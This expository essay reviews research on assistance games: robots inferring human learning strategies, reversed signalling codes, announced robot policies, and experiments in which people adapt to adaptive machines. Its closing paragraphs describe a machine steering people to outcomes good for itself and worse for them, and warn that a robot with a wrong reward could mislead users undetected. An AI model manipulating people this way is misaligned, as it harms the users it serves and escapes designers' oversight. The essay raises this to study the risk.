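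A person who learns well alone is not always the easiest to help. Someone following a "win-stay, lose-shift" rule repeats an option after a success and switches at random after a failure, so alone they never settle on the best option. But a robot can infer from each of their suggestions whether the last choice succeeded. It therefore knows everything the person has seen and can follow the best possible learning strategy itself. In simulations with four options and fifty rounds, a win-stay, lose-shift human with a trained robot averaged 3.5 fewer successes than always choosing the best option would give, while the best unassisted strategy averaged 3.2 fewer. Chan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to imperfect training of the robot.

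How well the robot can choose depends on how much the human's suggestions reveal about the best option. To choose wrongly at most 5% of the time among sixteen options, the robot needs at least 0.95 × 4 − 1 = 2.8 bits of information from the suggestions, or roughly as much as three yes-or-no answers can provide. Across twelve simulated human strategies, losses with assistance tended to be lower when the strategy revealed more about the best option in the first five rounds (a correlation of −0.82).

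These useful signals are also easy to misread. Because the robot makes the final choice, the person loses nothing by suggesting any option, and "win-shift, lose-stay" would carry the same information as the usual "win-stay, lose-shift". Suppose one option succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, and the person uses the reversed rule with a robot that expects the usual one. The robot mistakes every success for a failure, so it concludes that the worse option is better and earns 0.1 per round instead of 0.9.

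Hadfield-Menell proposes to solve this by letting the person's choices take effect. If the two take turns, or the robot decides each time whether to act or let the person act, someone who repeats failures and abandons successes gets worse results. That gives the person a reason to prefer the usual rule, win-stay, lose-shift, to its reverse, so the robot can expect it. However, signalling now competes with getting good results, and win-stay, lose-shift becomes less attractive than it was.

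Chan and colleagues also measured what happens when the robot expects the wrong kind of learner. The table shows the change in total reward over fifty rounds compared with no help:

| How the person chooses | Robot with the right model | Robot that expects someone who usually takes the best option so far | Robot that expects an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the best option so far | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
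| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

The last strategy is already close to optimal, so an imperfectly trained robot can only worsen its performance. With the other four, a robot that modeled the human as a simple learner always helped, while one that modeled the human as an expert did harm in three cases. A designer who knows only that users are still learning would do better with the simple model than the expert one.

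Years later, in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan describes the main result as showing that a robot which ignores a person's learning can keep them from ever discovering what they like. Chan now finds the result about informative strategies "pretty obvious" and worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting. Chan thinks the paper would have been stronger with even a toy application to real human data, and it leaves open how to build human learning into practical algorithms. These criticisms are fair, and they also apply to the table, since all five learners are textbook strategies. The danger of a reversed code doesn't depend on such details, however, because it arises whenever a signal has no consequences of its own.

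### Announcing the robot's policy

In the algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the robot adapts to a human whose behavior stays steady. A designer can also have the human adapt to a robot that stays the same. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) study a robot that commits to a policy at the start of each episode, which the human sees in full before choosing their own.

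If the human responds optimally to the robot's policy, the robot can announce its policy from any jointly optimal pair, and the two will achieve the joint optimum. This can happen when people read the robot's manual before play.

Committing to a policy also helps the robot learn what the person wants, because each announced policy puts the person in a different situation. In one simulated game, the players move a cart through a 7 × 7 maze to collect three rewards whose locations only the human knows. The human steers, and the robot can unlock two of the four doors around the cart at each step. By committing to different rules for the doors, the robot in effect builds different mazes and sees which way the human goes in each. It learned the rewards much better from responses to several mazes than from repeated responses to one. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the robot could create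 any environment, one well-chosen policy would reveal the reward function completely, apart from its scale and a constant, though they concede that few robots have that much control over their environment.

When people respond imperfectly, the best commitment may earn less than the joint optimum. Planning also becomes harder, because there may be no single policy that is best from every starting point. Suppose a person at a fork chooses between a right road worth 2 and a wrong road, and makes Boltzmann errors with β = 1. The robot can commit to rescuing anyone who takes the wrong road, which makes that road worth 0, or to leaving them there, which makes it worth −5:

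| Where the person starts | Robot commits to rescue | Robot commits to no rescue |
|---|---|---|
| At the fork | 1.76 | 1.99 |
| Already on the wrong road | 0 | −5 |

The person takes the wrong road 12% of the time when a rescue is available and less than 0.1% of the time when it isn't. The better commitment therefore depends on where people start. Standard planning methods work backwards and would always choose the rescue, since it is better for anyone who needs it. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that this difficulty can arise when a person makes Boltzmann errors, and even when they make random mistakes at a constant rate. Their approximate algorithms, which account for these errors, did better in simulation than planning for a perfect human.

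I would not build the robot that refuses to rescue people. Its advantage at the fork depends on everyone having read the announcement and on errors becoming rarer exactly as the formula predicts. If 5% of people still took the wrong road, its average would fall to 1.65, below the rescuing robot's average when 12% of people need rescuing.

### How people adapt to an adaptive machine

Few people would read a robot's full policy, but they can learn to respond to it by trial and error. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested this in three experiments with twenty people each. Participants moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their own action and a machine's, which they could not see. The machine had a different goal, so these were not assistance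 games.

In the first experiment, the machine kept adjusting its action to lower its own cost. When it adapted slowly, people settled at the equilibrium for simultaneous moves. Fast adaptation led them instead to the equilibrium for a game in which the human moves first and the machine follows, which was better for the human. People had in effect learned how the machine would react and made use of it.

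In the second experiment, the machine repeatedly used pairs of trials to estimate how each person responded, then chose its best policy against that estimate. This is much like a designer refitting a human model to the latest recordings. People changed their policies in turn, so a human model fitted before the first update would have been out of date by the end. Both sides moved towards a point where each had a correct model of the other.

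The task was much easier than learning an assistant's habits, because participants controlled one number and could see at once whether a movement helped. People in the 2019 Overcooked study also learned to work around their partners' habits within a game, but recent tests of assistants provide little evidence about longer use. In the Minecraft study, for example, each participant built only one house with the trained assistant.

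In the third experiment, the machine varied how strongly it reacted to the person's movements and kept the changes that lowered its own cost, without estimating what the person wanted. After about ten rounds, it had brought people to the outcome that was best for the machine but worse for them. They still chose good actions given the reactions the machine had selected.

If the human and robot share a reward, a robot that steers this well would be helping. If they also share a bowl-shaped cost with a single lowest point, all these equilibria lie at that point, regardless of who leads or how fast the robot learns. But a robot with the wrong reward function could use the same method to lead people to the wrong outcome, and a designer who checked only whether users were responding sensibly to the robot would not notice the problem.
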